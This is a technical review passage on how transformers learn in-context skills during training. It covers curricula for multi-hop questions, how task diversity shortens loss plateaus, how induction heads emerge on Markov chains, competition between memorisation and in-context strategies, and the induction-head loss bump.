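A network may be unable to learn a solution even if it could represent it. Wang and colleagues studied statistical query algorithms, a large class of algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, known to limited precision. They proved that if the training data contain only $k$-hop questions, these algorithms need either a number of examples or an amount of computation that grows exponentially with $k$. Gradient descent works in much the same way, so the result is a good guide to what it can learn, though the proof doesn't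 strictly cover every form of gradient descent.

In principle, a number of examples roughly proportional to $Nk$ would be enough to identify the hidden permutations. According to Wang and colleagues, learning them is still hard because partial solutions are uncorrelated with the right answer. A network that has learned some of the permutations therefore gets no training signal to guide it towards the rest.

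Training on easier questions about the same hidden permutations removes the exponential growth in training requirements. Wang and colleagues analysed a curriculum (training data in order of difficulty) that starts with 1-hop questions, then moves to 2, 4, 8 and so on up to $k$. In the first stage, the first layer learns the hidden permutations. In each later stage, one more layer learns to combine the shorter sequences of hops computed by the layer below it. The number of examples that the proof requires grows as $k^4N^6$, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling $k$ therefore multiplies this number by about 16, which is a large increase but far smaller than it would be under exponential growth.

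Wang and colleagues proved the same guarantee for training on all the lengths at once, so the easier questions don't have to come first. As long as one layer spreads its attention evenly, its output carries no information about particular items, and the slope for the next layer's attention weights is zero. The layers therefore learn one after another even on mixed data. The zero slopes in Reddy's formula produced a similar sequence, but here each stage is a complete task with its own right answers, which is much closer to the "intrinsic curriculum" he proposed.

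Wang and colleagues also trained a standard transformer with Adam. It failed to learn 4-hop questions from 4-hop examples alone, but succeeded when trained on 100,000 examples divided evenly among 1, 2 and 4 hops.

The proof uses a network in which the sequence is easier to achieve than in an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues fixed in advance the weights that determine what each layer copies and where it writes the result, and they gave every question length its own output layer. They also showed that the fixed weights would have a gradient of zero if they started at zero and had to be learned. Singh and colleagues had found that a second layer can't use a first layer's results until it learns where to find them, a problem the proof avoids.

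The lower bound is also limited because it depends on the hidden permutations. Without them there would be only one function to learn, and the argument wouldn't apply. So 1-hop questions help partly by teaching facts that the network stores in its weights. Another version of the task, called the $k$-hop induction head, puts everything in the prompt, and an ordinary induction head solves it when $k$ is 1. According to Wang and colleagues, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky found in 2024 that networks had difficulty learning the longer versions unless the training data included shorter ones. Of all these results, that one comes closest to a hierarchy with the induction head at the bottom, but it is an experimental observation, not a theorem.

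A similar barrier exists in reinforcement learning when the only reward is for a correct final answer. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that a transformer that can already do single steps will learn to combine a few of them, but that the training gradient becomes nearly zero beyond a certain number of steps. Supervising the steps directly avoids this barrier.

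### When the order of training matters

Mixed data are enough in the proof by Wang and colleagues, but in several experiments training on mixed data worked less well than training in stages. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) reports that transformers failed to generalise when they trained on two recurrence rules at once, with 10% of the inputs masked. They succeeded when the second rule was added after the first. Adding the second rule temporarily lowered accuracy on the first, but further training restored it.

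*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found a similar effect in language models. Training first on problems in the form of graphs and then on problems in natural language gave 78% accuracy on the natural-language ones, while mixing the two kinds gave 38% with the same amount of training. However, starting with problems in code gave only 38%, compared with 54% for training on natural language alone. The paper concludes that the first stage has to build a strong foundation, which training on code hadn't done.

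Such results do not necessarily show that skills form a hierarchy. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained two-layer transformers on two copying tasks. The network had to infer from four examples in the prompt whether to copy the first or the last token of a five-token string. When both tasks were equally common throughout training, only 22 of 100 runs reached 90% accuracy on new prompts. Many of the others memorised the 20,000 training prompts instead. When one task made up 90% of the data at first and its share gradually fell to half, all 100 runs succeeded.

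The results were equivalent whichever of the two tasks dominated at the start, so the benefit didn't come from putting an easier task first. The second task also didn't seem to build on the first, since the two used largely separate parts of the network. In networks that began with copying the last token, disabling the attention heads in the second layer reduced accuracy on copying the first token to 2%, while accuracy on copying the last token stayed at 99%. Concentrating on one task can therefore help a network learn another that uses little of what it learned for the first.

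### Learning several tasks at once

The most extensive measurements of how tasks affect one another are in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024). Each prompt contains inputs and outputs of an unknown function, and the network has to predict the output for a new input. This format comes from *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022), which also reported that training went faster when the prompts started simple and gradually became harder.

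Kim and colleagues used 120 input-output pairs per prompt, and in their main experiments each input was a list of ten numbers. In linear regression, for example, the output is a weighted sum of these numbers, with new coefficients in every prompt. In sparse parity, each number is +1 or −1 and the output is the product of two or three of them. This resembles the products in the staircase example, but the positions of the multiplied numbers change from prompt to prompt, so the network can't store them in its weights.

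A 12-layer transformer was trained on each of six tasks alone and on every combination of them. For each task, the table shows how many thousand training steps the network took to leave the plateau, averaged over all combinations of a given size that included the task. Each setup was run three times.

| Task | Alone | With 1 other | With 2 others | With all 5 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 35.6 | 13.8 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
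| Sparse linear regression | 33.8 | 17.5 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| Quadratic regression | 17.1 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| LeakyReLU regression | 9.7 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Sparse parity, two inputs | over 1,000 | 26.5 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Sparse parity, three inputs | over 1,000 | 60.3 | 9.6 | 3.2 |

The reduction in prompts per task is even larger than the reduction in training steps, because each step used 64 prompts in total, split evenly among the tasks. A network trained only on linear regression left the plateau after about 2.3 million linear regression prompts, compared with about 20,000 for a network trained on all six tasks.

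The same thing happened in Mamba and Hyena, which are not transformers, so the explanation probably isn't specific to attention heads. It also happened in a task with words, where the network saw five examples of choosing one word from a list of four, always from the same position, and then had to choose from a new list. Trained on this task alone, the network stayed on the plateau for more than 180,000 steps. Adding an easier version with lists of two words shortened the plateau to 3,200 steps.

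The word task is a good example of an easier task helping a harder one, but most of the table doesn't show that pattern. Linear regression is mathematically simpler than quadratic regression, yet its plateau was about twice as long when the network trained on it alone. LeakyReLU regression (a weighted sum, halved if it is negative) had the shortest plateau of the six tasks when trained alone, and training it alongside slower tasks shortened its plateau further. So the tasks generally help one another, whereas in a hierarchy we would expect mostly the simpler tasks to help the harder ones.

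### What the network knows on the plateau

Kim and colleagues found that during the plateau, the network's output closely matches the best possible answer based only on the type of task, not the particular examples. They call this no-context learning, although the network does use the prompt to recognise the type of task.

In two-input parity, for example, accuracy during the plateau is about 55%, above the 50% expected from random guessing. Suppose that five of the ten inputs are +1 and five are −1. Then 25 of the 45 possible pairs multiply to −1, so −1 is the better guess for a network that hasn't learned which pair matters. Making the better guess for every possible set of inputs gives an average accuracy of about 55%.

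The network learns to recognise the type of task, a simpler use of the prompt, before it learns to work out the particular function. That supports the claim that simpler skills come first, and it resembles the context guessing in Reddy's slow phase. But Kim and colleagues didn't prevent the network from learning to recognise task types, so the experiment doesn't show whether doing so helps it leave the plateau.

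### Starting from a network that knows another task

Training on several tasks together doesn't show whether having learned one task helps with another. To test this, Kim and colleagues trained a network on one task, saved a copy (a checkpoint) just as it left the plateau, and then trained that copy on a second task.

The second plateau was shorter in these experiments, including those with the word tasks, which supports the dependence claim. But the effect on the total time to learn the second task was less consistent.

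The size of the effect is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues calculated the saving by dividing the new plateau length by the average from the table, but plateau lengths vary a lot between runs, so a small difference could be luck. For example, the sparse linear regression network that supplied one of the checkpoints left its plateau after 7,000 steps, about a fifth of the average for that task.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the tasks share some structure, that learning this structure is the slow part, and that several tasks together make it easier to find. An induction head is an obvious candidate for the structure, so they designed a retrieval task to test it. Each prompt lists key-value pairs and then repeats one of the keys, and the network has to give its value. A key's value varies between prompts, so the network has to find the right one in the prompt by matching and copying.

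Kim and colleagues trained one network on retrieval with continuous numbers and another on retrieval with +1s and −1s. The first left its plateau after 50,000 steps and the second after 105,000. The researchers then trained the first network on the regression task and the second on the parity task. The earlier training didn't significantly shorten the plateaus on these tasks.

This result is serious evidence against the broadest form of the cascade hypothesis, in which learning one in-context operation generally makes others easier. If an induction head were a general foundation for in-context learning, this experiment should have shown some benefit. The lack of benefit can't be because checkpoints never help, since the regression checkpoints did.

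The result is weaker evidence against a narrower form of the hypothesis, in which an induction head helps only with operations that reuse its parts. The inputs in the regression tasks are random continuous numbers, so a new input almost never matches an earlier one and there is nothing to look up. Kim and colleagues say it is unclear whether an induction head is useful for their tasks at all. They also did not identify an induction head in the network, but reasonably inferred that it had one because an induction head would solve the retrieval task. A better test would use a harder task that clearly requires matching and copying, such as a two-hop question.

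### The unidentified common structure

Kim and colleagues don't identify the common structure, and one exception makes it harder to identify. They trained a network on quadratic regression together with Regbench, a benchmark of in-context tasks in which the network has to infer the rules of a random automaton (a simple machine that generates strings). The plateau for quadratic regression became shorter but the one for Regbench didn't, so training on two tasks together can speed up only one of them. They therefore describe their finding as a general tendency, not a law.

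The effect may not be specific to in-context learning. Kim and colleagues reproduced it in a two-layer network trained without prompts to learn several functions of the same features. The plateau was much shorter when the functions were different than when they were all drawn from the same distribution. Training on different functions of the same features seems to make those features easier to learn.

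Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out a mathematical version of this explanation in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*. They analysed a one-layer transformer without softmax and two overlapping linear regression tasks. The weights the network has to infer can vary in some directions in both tasks, and in other directions in only one. The shared directions receive a stronger training signal, so the network learns them first.

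If the network's own weights all start at a small value $\alpha$, the time to learn the shared directions grows as $1/\alpha$, while the remaining directions need only a time proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$. Most of the plateau is therefore spent on what the tasks have in common, and the rest follows quickly. Compared with a single task that covers all the same directions, the time falls to a fraction

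$$\rho = \frac{1+\kappa}{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}$$

where $\kappa$ measures the overlap and lies between 0 and 1. The formula gives no saving when the tasks have nothing in common or are identical.

This gives Kim and colleagues' hypothesis a plausible mechanism but doesn't explain the size of the effect they found. The fraction never falls below 0.83, a reduction of at most 17%, while adding one other task shortened the linear regression plateau by 61% on average. The analysis also relies on an approximation for how the two groups of directions grow together.

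Kwon and colleagues did see the predicted order in a six-layer transformer with ordinary attention. They trained it on linear regression with ten inputs and on a version that used only five of them. The loss fell first on the five-input version and soon afterwards on the full one. In this case the simpler task is part of the harder one, so the result fits the claim that simpler skills are learned first well.

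Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a list. During the loss plateau, the network could already copy the first number, the one part of the answer that needs no addition. The plateau disappeared when they supplied the final embeddings and attention weights from the start, but not when they supplied only the embeddings or only the later layers, so the slow part was learning where to attend.

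The common structure could therefore be an attention pattern, but that is unlikely to be the full explanation. All of Kim and colleagues' regression and parity prompts alternate inputs and outputs, so a network presumably has to connect each output with the input before it. Their retrieval prompts alternate keys and values in the same way, and an induction head would have to make the same connection, yet training on retrieval gave no significant benefit.

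### A task built from two others

Kim and colleagues' tasks are mostly not built from one another. Lee, Lampinen and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, designed a task that combines two simpler ones. The two subtasks are to compute $a^x$ and $b^x$, and the composite task is to compute

$$b^{\,a^x} \bmod 59$$

where "mod 59" means the remainder after division by 59. The subtasks use the same remainder. The numbers $a$ and $b$ change from prompt to prompt, and the network has to infer them from examples.

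For instance, if $a = 2$, $b = 6$ and $x = 6$, then $a^x$ is 64. The answer to the first subtask is 5, because $64 - 59 = 5$. But using 5 as the exponent in the second subtask gives 47, while the correct composite answer is 46. The powers of $b$ repeat every 58 steps, not 59, so the right exponent is $64 - 58 = 6$. The network therefore can't solve the composite task just by passing the first subtask's answer to the second. It has to extract information about $a$ and $b$ and use it in a slightly different calculation.

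Each prompt contained 24 examples. Lee and colleagues' 10-10-4 prompts had ten examples of the first subtask, ten of the second and four of the composite, while their 4-4-16 prompts had four, four and sixteen. They also trained comparison networks on prompts with 24 composite examples, with the subtasks in separate prompts. All the networks had eight layers. The tests used pairs of $a$ and $b$ that were absent from training, although each number had appeared in other pairs.

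After training on prompts that included the subtasks, the networks could often answer the first composite question correctly. Lee and colleagues call this zero-shot because the prompt contains no earlier example of the composite task. But the prompt does contain many examples of the subtasks, so this ability differs from following an instruction with no examples.

The two arrangements led to different orders of learning.

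| Arrangement | Learned first | Learned next | Learned last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-4 | The subtasks | The composite, both with and without composite examples | – |
| 4-4-16 | The composite, from many examples of it | The subtasks | The composite without examples of it |

A network can learn the harder task before the easier ones if the prompts contain enough examples of it. With 4-4-16, the network learned the composite directly, as the comparison networks did. Only its zero-shot ability required learning the subtasks first, and it improved sharply soon after the network had learned them. This is evidence against a general claim about order, because the order depended on how many examples of each task the prompts contained.

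To see how the networks solved the composite task, Lee and colleagues used linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular value from a network's internal vectors. In the 10-10-4 networks, the probes could recover the intermediate exponent and the value of $b$ throughout the composite examples, most clearly in the middle layers. In the 4-4-16 networks, they could recover them well only at the first composite question. The networks seemed to combine the subtasks before they had seen any composite examples, and to rely more on those examples once they were available.

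A probe shows that information is present but not that the network uses it, and Lee and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as correlational. They did not alter the internal vectors to see whether the answers changed. They found some further support by changing the prompts, showing a network the subtasks for one pair of numbers and then composite examples for a different pair. The 10-10-4 networks failed and didn't improve with more composite examples, so they relied on information from the subtask examples. The 4-4-16 networks improved slightly.

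The results come from only two random seeds, so the exact timing may vary. Before the first composite question, the only information about $a$ and $b$ is in the subtask examples, so a network could hardly have succeeded zero-shot before it learned to use those examples. The order is therefore less informative than how soon zero-shot success followed.

The comparison networks also trained on the subtasks, with a similar weight in the loss. The networks differed in whether the subtasks and the composite task appeared in the same prompt. The experiment therefore shows that networks learn to combine skills when their prompts include the subtasks alongside the composite task, but it doesn't measure how much longer a network would take to learn the composite task if it had never learned the subtasks.

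## When the simpler strategy delays or displaces the harder one

In those experiments, learning one task usually helped with another or made no clear difference, as when Kim and colleagues moved a network from retrieval to regression. But in such transfers, the old skill doesn't solve the new task. When two strategies solve the same task, the one the network learns first may hinder learning of the other, because it leaves less room for improvement. Researchers have studied this most closely with Markov chains.

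### Counting symbols and counting pairs

A Markov chain generates a random sequence of symbols in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the one before it. In a chain with the symbols A and B, for example, A might follow A 20% of the time and follow B 90% of the time. To predict the next symbol of an unfamiliar chain, a network has to estimate these probabilities from the prompt.

Suppose the prompt is A B A B A B A A B A. The network could predict the next symbol from how often each symbol occurs. The prompt has six As and four Bs. Adding one to each count, a standard correction for short sequences, gives A a probability of 7/12, or 58%. The network could also predict from which symbol follows which. The prompt ends in A, and the earlier As were followed by B four times and by A once. With the same correction, B has a probability of 5/7, or 71%. The two strategies give different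 predictions, and counting pairs is better because the next symbol depends on the current one.

A model needs only one layer of uniform attention to count symbols, because this averages the whole prompt. To count pairs, it normally needs an induction head. This head attends equally to every symbol that came right after an earlier A (here B, B, B, A and B), instead of copying just one of them.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on 100-symbol sequences, each generated by a new random Markov chain, mostly with two or three distinct symbols. The networks first gave every symbol the same probability. They soon predicted about as well as symbol counting would, stayed near that level for a long time, and then switched abruptly to counting pairs. A one-layer network never did noticeably better than symbol counting,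 even with eight times as much training.

Edelman and colleagues also tried sequences in which each symbol depended on the previous two. A network with three heads in each layer learned to count single symbols, then pairs, then triples, with long plateaus and sudden drops in the loss. This is some of the best evidence that models learn simpler skills first, because it covers three operations and ranks their simplicity by the number of symbols, a measure that doesn't have to be chosen after seeing the results.

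### A test of whether counting symbols causes the delay

Edelman and colleagues varied the chains to test whether counting symbols helps or hinders the network in learning to count pairs. Let $a$ be the probability that A follows A, and $b$ the probability that A follows B. In the original task, $a$ and $b$ are independent and can be anything from 0 to 1.

If $b$ is close to $a$, the current symbol hardly matters and counting symbols works nearly as well as any strategy can. If $b$ is close to $1-a$, the two symbols are about equally common in the long run and counting them is useless. For example, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ produce long runs of As and Bs, with about as many As as Bs overall.

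Edelman and colleagues trained networks on a range of chains between these extremes and tested every network on the original chains. The networks trained on chains where symbol counting was useless learned much faster and had no long plateau. They conclude that the simpler solution may delay the better one, and contrast this with the work of Abbe and colleagues, in which partial solutions speed up learning.

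A simplified model without softmax suggests how the delay could happen. In the first step of training, its second layer already starts to match the right symbols. But that step pushes the first layer most strongly to attend to the current symbol, while an induction head requires it to attend to the previous one. Attention to the previous symbol becomes strongest only after the second step. If the second layer changes slowly, the network moves towards counting symbols in the meantime. When $b = 1-a$, most of the push towards the current symbol disappears.

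The simplified model also predicted a side effect: the first layer temporarily favours looking back by any odd number of places. Edelman and colleagues found the same pattern in their real transformers, so the model probably captures part of what happens in them. However, the simplified model spent little or no time counting symbols during training, although it could have done so. A network can therefore learn to use pairs without relying on the simpler strategy for long.

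### Four phases of learning

In a later paper on the same task, Gibson, Reddy and a third co-author used ten symbols, sequences of up to 256 symbols and a fixed set of $K$ chains that recurred throughout training. The network can therefore also store the chains in its weights and use the prompt only to identify which chain produced it. This brings the number of strategies to four.

| | From single symbols | From pairs |
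|---|---|---|
| For any chain | Predict the symbols that are common in the prompt | Predict what usually followed the current symbol |
| For stored chains | Recognise the chain by its symbol frequencies | Recognise the chain by its pairs |

Gibson and colleagues compared a two-layer transformer with an ideal version of each strategy and found that it was nearly always close to one of the four. It started by counting symbols whatever the value of $K$. What came next depended on $K$:

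- With few chains, it recognised stored chains by their symbol frequencies, and then gradually by their pairs. It never formed an induction head.
- With many chains, it jumped abruptly to counting pairs, which also worked on chains it had never seen.
- In between, it jumped to counting pairs but later lost this ability as it memorised the chains.

The first boundary was at about 94 chains. The second, above which the network would never switch to memorising, was estimated by extrapolation at about 7,000 chains.

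The network moved from single symbols to pairs abruptly when it had to work on any chain, and gradually when it memorised. So progress from a simpler operation to a harder one isn't always sudden, and the shape of the learning curve depends on the mechanism the network is building.

In both mechanisms, the first layer attends to the previous symbol. The second layer of a memorising network then averages information about all the pairs into one vector that identifies the chain, instead of looking for matches. When Gibson and colleagues moved this vector from one prompt to another, the network predicted according to the first prompt's chain.

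They also forced the second layer to attend uniformly, so it could not form an induction head. Networks with large enough vectors still went through all four phases, including the one in which they predicted unfamiliar chains from pairs. So even here, the harder ability doesn't strictly require an induction head.

Gibson and colleagues expect a sequence of such transitions in deeper networks trained on longer-range patterns. This would resemble Reddy's cascade, but they haven't tested the prediction.

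### Two weak pushes towards an induction head

To explain the jump, Gibson and colleagues built a much smaller model for the case of unlimited chains. Its prediction is a weighted mixture of four pathways:

| Weight | What the pathway contributes |
|---|---|
| $w_A$ | The last symbol, repeated |
| $w_B$ | The first layer's average of the prompt |
| $w_C$ | The second layer's average of the prompt |
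| $w_D$ | The second layer's average of the first layer's averages |

Two parameters, $\delta$ and $\beta$, control the attention. The first layer gives the previous symbol a score of $\delta$ and every other symbol a score of 0. The second layer gives each position a score of $\beta$ times the current symbol's share of what the first layer recorded there. A finished induction head uses only the $w_C$ pathway, with large values of $\beta$ and $\delta$.

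Both parameters start at zero, so attention is uniform and the last three pathways all output the symbol frequencies. Training quickly reduces $w_A$ to zero, because repeating the last symbol is a poor guess on average. The other three weights are then about 1/3 each, so the model predicts the next symbol from the symbol frequencies.

A rough calculation suggests that only the product $\beta\delta$ affects the loss at this point. The model would then be on a saddle point, as in Reddy's experiment with $L = N$, and might drift in the wrong direction. A more careful calculation finds that each parameter also has a weak push of its own, and both pushes are in the right direction:

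$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{\log N}{N}\,w_C\,I, \qquad \frac{d\delta}{dt} \approx \frac{\log N}{N}\,w_C\,I\,\beta + \frac{1}{N}\,w_B\,F$$

Here $N$ is the length of the prompt, and $I$ and $F$ are numbers that depend on the chains.

The push on $\beta$ comes from a slight unevenness in the first layer's averages. Suppose B usually follows A and the prompt ends in A. At each position, the first layer records the average of all the symbols so far. Where the symbol is B, this record contains slightly more As than usual, because an A probably came just before. The model can therefore find likely next symbols by giving more weight to positions whose records contain more As. The effect at position $i$ is only about $1/i$, but the effects add up to about $\log N$ over the whole prompt. $I$ measures how much the next symbol depends on the current one, and it is never negative.

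The leading push on $\delta$ comes from the $w_B$ pathway, which the finished induction head doesn't use. In a random chain, a symbol is slightly more likely than average to return after two steps; with ten symbols, the probability averages 10.8% instead of 10%. The model can exploit this by giving the previous symbol more weight when it averages the prompt. The gain is tiny, but it leads the first layer to attend to the previous symbol, which the second layer requires. Gibson and colleagues call such biases "fortuitously oriented", since they have little to do with the final solution.

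To test this explanation, they redrew the second-to-last symbol of each sequence after generating the rest, which removes the two-step pattern but leaves the longer-range statistics intact. Without that pattern to drive it directly, $\delta$ can grow only through $\beta$. Since $\beta$ grows in proportion to the time $t$, $\delta$ should grow as $t^2$ instead of $t$. The simulations showed this change, while $\beta$ grew in proportion to $t$ in both cases. Less simplified networks roughly matched these growth rates when their starting weights were large, but not when they were small.

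With ten symbols, $I$ and $F$ are both roughly 0.08, so in a prompt of 1,024 symbols $\beta$ starts out growing about seven times as fast as $\delta$. The push on $\beta$ therefore sets the waiting time. Once the parameters reach a value of around 1, the loss falls off a cliff like the one in Reddy's earlier model. The wait before the jump grows as

$$\tau \sim \frac{N}{\log N}$$

Going from 256 to 1,024 symbols should make it 3.2 times as long. If the network learns to predict every symbol in the sequence, not just the last, the formula becomes $N/(\log N)^2$ and the factor is about 2.6.

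These formulas held for plain gradient descent, both in the small model and in a fuller transformer. With AdamW (a variant of Adam) and prediction at every position, the wait hardly depended on prompt length. With rotary position encoding, which many language models use to represent the order of tokens, the formula failed. The network in which Gibson and colleagues observed the four phases used both AdamW and rotary encoding. Their theory therefore explains well why a plateau occurs and why it ends, but it can't predict how long one would last in a language model.

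### Is the simpler strategy really the obstacle?

This theory partly undercuts the conclusion that counting symbols delays counting pairs. Uniform attention already counts symbols, so a network that starts with it begins close to the simpler strategy and doesn't have to learn that strategy first. The plateau is long because the gradients are small, of order $\log N/N$ or less. One of the pathways that counts symbols also contributes the leading term in the gradient on $\delta$, which helps the induction head form.

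There is also a problem with the test by Edelman and colleagues. Making symbol counting useless also made each symbol depend more strongly on the one before. With two symbols, the strength of this dependence is $(a-b)^2$. It averages 1/6 in the original chains and 1/3 when $b = 1-a$. In the formulas above, $F$ is exactly this average, so the push on $\delta$ doubles, and $I$ at least doubles as well. The networks might therefore have learned faster even if counting symbols did no harm. (The formulas may not carry over directly, because Edelman and colleagues also used AdamW.)

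However, counting symbols is a much better strategy with two symbols than with ten. The table gives the approximate average loss of each strategy on long prompts.

| Chains | Equal probabilities | Counting symbols | Counting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two symbols, original | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Two symbols, $b = 1-a$ | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Ten symbols | 2.30 | 2.26 | 1.93 |

Counting the symbols achieves about 60% of the possible reduction in loss when there are two symbols, but only about 10% when there are ten. If the simpler strategy delays the harder one by leaving little loss to reduce, the delay should be substantial with two symbols and hardly noticeable with ten. Gibson and colleagues' ten-symbol results therefore don't rule out a delay in the two-symbol task, though nobody has clearly demonstrated one.

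A cleaner test would keep the dependence between neighbours fixed and change only how informative the frequencies are. For example, $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0.25$ make the two symbols equally common, while $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$ make 80% of the symbols A. The difference between $a$ and $b$ is 0.5 in both cases.

### When memorising wins the race

The evidence that one strategy can displace another is stronger. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks, differing only in random seed, with 94 chains, which is right at the boundary. Some networks formed an induction head early, others still hadn't formed one after 50,000 training steps, and few fell in between.

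They explain this as a race. Suppose the network's prediction is a mixture of two strategies,

$$\hat{\pi} = \vartheta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\vartheta)\,\hat{\pi}_b$$

Training increases the weight of whichever strategy currently predicts better. Each strategy's gradient is proportional to its weight, so the one that falls behind also improves more slowly. If the weights adjust quickly, a small early lead can determine which strategy the model ends up using, even if the other would eventually have predicted better.

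Two experiments each changed how quickly the network learned one of the competing strategies. In the first, Gibson and colleagues reduced the gradient for attention to the previous symbol to a tenth of its normal size, without changing what the network computed. This roughly doubled the boundary, the number of chains the network needed before it would form an induction head. In the second, they made memorising easier by giving the network the identity of the chain each sequence came from, which raised the boundary about tenfold.

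The first experiment did not change the network's capacity, so the boundary depends at least partly on how quickly the network learns each strategy. Both experiments intervened on training, and their results are the opposite of what the dependence claim describes, because a network that learns one strategy sooner may never learn the other.

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, had already derived a formula for this kind of competition. Each of their prompts contained 100 items, each with one of two labels, and then repeated one item for the network to label. The items came from a fixed set, so the network could either memorise the labels or look them up in the prompt. A one-layer transformer could do this because each item and its label shared a single token. It memorised the labels when the set was much smaller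 than about 10,000 items and learned to use the prompt when the set was much larger.

In their simplified model, the feedforward part of the network memorises and the attention head looks things up. Let $\beta$ again be the strength of matching, and let $w$ be how strongly the output follows the label that the head retrieves. Early in training,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^{\beta} - c_2 w\right), \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,w\,e^{\beta}$$

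where $N$ is the number of items in the prompt and $c_2$ is a number between 0 and 1. The important quantity is $c_1$, the average probability that the memorising part gives to the wrong label. It starts at about 0.5. If memorising brings it down to 0.01, the attention head learns 50 times more slowly. If memorising becomes perfect first, the head never learns to use the prompt at all.

The theory predicts that the number of items at the boundary grows as $N^{1.43}$, and Nguyen and Reddy measured an exponent of 1.41 in the full transformer. This strongly supports the idea that the relative speed of the two strategies determines which one the network learns, at least in this task. The network had enough capacity to memorise even the larger sets they tested.

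The same paper describes a weak strategy that helps. Because the right answer is one of the 100 labels in the prompt, guessing the more common label works about 54% of the time. This is barely better than chance, but it pushes $w$ in the right direction. When Nguyen and Reddy gave every prompt exactly 50 labels of each kind, this push disappeared and the starting point became a saddle. Far more runs then failed to learn to use the prompt, and the boundary moved to much larger sets. This closely resembles the failures that Reddy found when he made context guessing useless.

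### Strategies that share parts and compete

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, the group that had earlier run the clamping experiments, found both effects in a single network. They trained two-layer transformers on similar prompts, with two labelled images and a third to label, but each of the 12,800 classes of handwritten characters now kept the same label throughout training. As in earlier studies, the networks learned to use the prompt and then lost this ability with further training.

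The networks ended up relying on both memory and the prompt. They recalled which label belonged to an image but chose only from the labels in the prompt. If the right label was missing, they did little better than chance. Singh and colleagues call this context-constrained in-weights learning.

To see which strategy the networks were using, the researchers swapped the two labels in the prompt so that it contradicted the training data. Early in training, the networks followed the prompt, but by the end they followed what they had learned in training. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences.

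The two strategies use almost the same second layer, which attends to the right label and copies it to the output. The change was in the first layer, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own token. Singh and colleagues checked this by replacing every checkpoint's second layer with the one from the end of training. After the initial plateau, the altered checkpoints behaved much like the originals, including those from the period when the network was following the prompt. When they instead froze the first layer at some checkpoint, the network's behaviour stayed as it was at that point.

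This sharing helps explain why the network learns to use the prompt, a strategy it later abandons. Singh and colleagues report that the in-context strategy could not develop quickly on its own in this task. It needed the slower strategy to develop at the same time, because both need the second layer. But it appeared only if the slower strategy was still incomplete, so it never formed when the network memorised the labels too quickly. This may explain why some kinds of training data prevented in-context learning in the experiments by Chan and colleagues.

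This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that networks learn simpler strategies first. The memory-based strategy is simpler in that it needs only one layer, while the in-context strategy needs two. Yet the network relied on the in-context strategy first, presumably because the memory-based one required memorising 12,800 labels. The number of layers a strategy needs is therefore a poor guide to how soon a network will learn it.

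The displacement isn't inevitable either. The third image was normally a different drawing of a character from the prompt. When Singh and colleagues reused the exact drawing from the prompt, the memory-based strategy lost its long-term advantage and the network kept using the prompt.

### Shared parts and remaining error

A small extension of the toy model from the clamping experiments, in which $a \times b \times c$ has to equal 1, shows how the two effects combine. Suppose that a simpler strategy already supplies an amount $r$ of the answer, so that the output is $r + abc$. With half the squared error as the loss, the speed at which $a$ improves is

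$$(1 - r - abc)\;bc$$

The first factor is the error that remains, and the second is the product of the other parts. As before, raising the shared part $b$ from 0.1 to 1 makes $a$ improve about ten times as fast. But if the simpler strategy that raised $b$ has also removed 90% of the error, the two effects cancel and $a$ improves no faster than it did at first.

In general, a simpler strategy speeds up learning of a harder one if it supplies parts the harder one needs, and slows it down if it has already removed most of the loss the harder one would remove. Context guessing in Reddy's task helps because it trains the classifier and still leaves more than half of the loss. A strategy that memorises nearly all the answers removes almost all of the error, and any parts it supplies may come too late to help.

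## From induction heads to task representations in language models

Researchers can study a large language model's training by comparing its checkpoints, disabling its heads and changing which tokens count towards the loss, though nobody can reduce that training to a three-parameter formula. They have applied these methods most thoroughly to one possible two-step chain, from induction heads to a second group of heads that encode which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate, such as naming a country's capital. If induction heads help this second group to develop, at least one link of Reddy's cascade exists in real language models.

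### The loss bump

After following 34 transformers through training, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do much more than copying, and that they and their close relatives might carry out most in-context learning in large models.

They started from a small bump in the training loss, the only place where the curve doesn't flatten steadily. They measured in-context learning as the gap in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, which later papers call the token-loss difference. During the bump, this gap rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 in both large and small models. Induction heads formed during the same period.

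The loss curve averages over so many tokens that most changes in a model don't show up, so a visible bump means many predictions changed at once. Most of these changes involved repetition. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, for example, a model became much better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

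Timing alone is weak evidence, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened, in two ways. The first was to change the architecture so that an induction head no longer needed two layers. They let each head blend the key at every position with the key before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

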